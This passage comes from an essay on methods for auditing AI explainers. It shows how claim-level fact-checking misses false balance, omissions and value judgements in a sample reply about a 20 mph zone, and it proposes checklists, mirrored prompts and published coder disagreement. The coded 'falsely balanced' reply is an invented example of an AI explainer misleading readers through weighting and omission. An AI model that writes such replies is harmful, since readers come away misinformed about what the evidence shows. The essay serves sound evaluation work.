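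An explanation of the 20 mph post could mislead in the same way: "The zone began. Injuries rose across the city. The council published a forecast that injuries would fall." Each sentence is true, but together they suggest that the council published its forecast to cover up bad news. It actually published the forecast before the zone began.

Splitting a text into claims also removes much of its emphasis and tone, including whether a finding comes before or after the doubts about it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, makes the related point that splitting a text may preserve what it states but lose what it implies.

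Filtering for checkable claims also hides value judgments. VeriScore excludes opinions, so it would drop the statement in one of the three sample replies that the zone "deserves more time." An auditor who used it would miss that the explainer had taken a side on a question of value.

### Coding the falsely balanced reply

The table shows how a coder might treat the falsely balanced reply to the 20 mph post, using the stipulated record. The first three columns are ordinary claim-level coding, with a value claim added. The last two record how prominently the reply presents each claim and what it leaves out.

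| Claim | Kind | Verdict | Weight given | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The effect of the zone is disputed. | Empirical | True | Opens the reply, in place of an answer | Which way the evidence leans |
| Critics say injuries rose. | Empirical | True that they say it | Half a sentence | The rise was citywide; injuries fell in the zone and fell less on similar streets |
| Critics say the council hid a report. | Empirical | True that they say it | The same as the claim about injuries | Nothing in the record supports the accusation |
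| The council expected injuries to fall. | Empirical | Supported by its forecast | One sentence, weakened by "claims" | The council had published the forecast |
| Some studies support such zones and others don't. | Empirical | Roughly true | Presented as an even split | Two found fewer injuries, one found no change and none found an increase |
| Both sides make valid points. | Value | Evidence can't settle it | Closes the reply | What the points are |

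None of the reply's five empirical claims is false under Forum AI's rule, so its error rate would be zero. The 115-word reply that meets the standards would also get zero. An auditor who read only the verdict column couldn't tell a misleading explanation from a fair one.

F1@K scores the fair reply above the falsely balanced one, but only because the fair reply makes more supported claims. If K were 10, the falsely balanced reply would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, for a score of 0.67. The fair reply makes at least ten supported claims, so it would score 1. But the falsely balanced reply could also score 1 by adding five true facts about the history of speed limits.

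Two of the verdicts depend on the phrase "critics say", which makes a statement true as long as somebody said it. Coders should therefore judge both whether critics made the claim and whether the claim itself has support. They would then label the accusation about the hidden report "no support", and the auditor could see that the reply had repeated it without comment.

Whether a coder accepts the sentence about studies depends on how strict the coder is. A lenient coder would accept it because the studies did differ, but a strict one would reject it because "others" is plural and only one study found no benefit.

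The last two columns show most of the reply's faults, but filling them in takes judgement. Coders could easily disagree about whether "claims" weakens the council's statement or whether a missing comparison with similar streets is important. The table also has no place to record that the six sentences together give the impression that the evidence is evenly divided.

### How to repair the method

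An auditor can make omissions easier to find by listing the points that any fair reply must contain before anyone reads the replies. For the 20 mph post, the list might be:

- injuries rose across the city;
- they fell in the zone;
- they fell less on similar streets;
- one year of figures is weak evidence;
- two of the three studies elsewhere found fewer injuries, and none found more;
- the council published a forecast of a fall, and nothing shows that it hid a report;
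- the figures can't settle whether to scrap the zone, and each side has a case.

Coders then check whether a reply contains each point. They find all seven in the 115-word reply and none in full in the falsely balanced one. This method replaces the question "Is anything missing?" with seven questions that have fairly clear answers.

Fox and colleagues found that checking claim by claim helps AI judges only partly. One method listed the facts from the consultation and checked the note for each. It flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A single prompt that told the judge to follow the same steps flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the complete ones. Both methods missed most of the notes with omissions, so people should do at least some of the checking.

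The list also gives a lot of power to whoever writes it. A supporter of the zone might leave out the citywide rise, and an opponent might leave out the comparison with similar streets. People from both sides should write it together and publish it with the results. The list should be short, since a reply of 120 words can't cover 20 points.

Mirrored posts, like the paired prompts Anthropic and Forum AI already use, can show whether an explainer treats both sides alike. A mirror of the 20 mph post might read: "Injuries FELL because of the zone. Its opponents knew it would work and hid the report. Keep it." A fair explainer would call the causal claim too confident, find no evidence for the accusation and leave the decision to residents. It shouldn't reach opposite conclusions about injuries for the sake of symmetry, because the facts are the same for both posts. An auditor could also test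 how the explainer handles unwelcome facts by supplying a second invented record, in which injuries rose in the zone, and checking whether it reports the rise as plainly as the fall.

Coders should also judge the reply as a whole. They could say what an ordinary reader would conclude from it about the evidence, and compare that with the record. They should not be the same coders who fill in the claim table, because someone who has just marked five claims as true may be inclined to approve of the reply. NewsBench suggests that trained coders can reach reasonable agreement about whole answers if they have detailed rules.

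Finally, auditors should publish how the coders divided on each claim. Goldfarb and colleagues admit that settling every disagreement with a single label can hide ambiguity that matters, and they plan to record it in future. In Niwa and colleagues' data, a claim was labelled "Supported" if one annotator found evidence for it and two found nothing either way, just as it was if all three found evidence. That is a sensible rule, since one person may find what others missed, but anyone who sees only the label can't tell the two cases apart. If auditors reported that three coders accepted the sentence about studies of 20 mph zones and two rejected it because of the word "others", the explainer's developer would know exactly what to fix.
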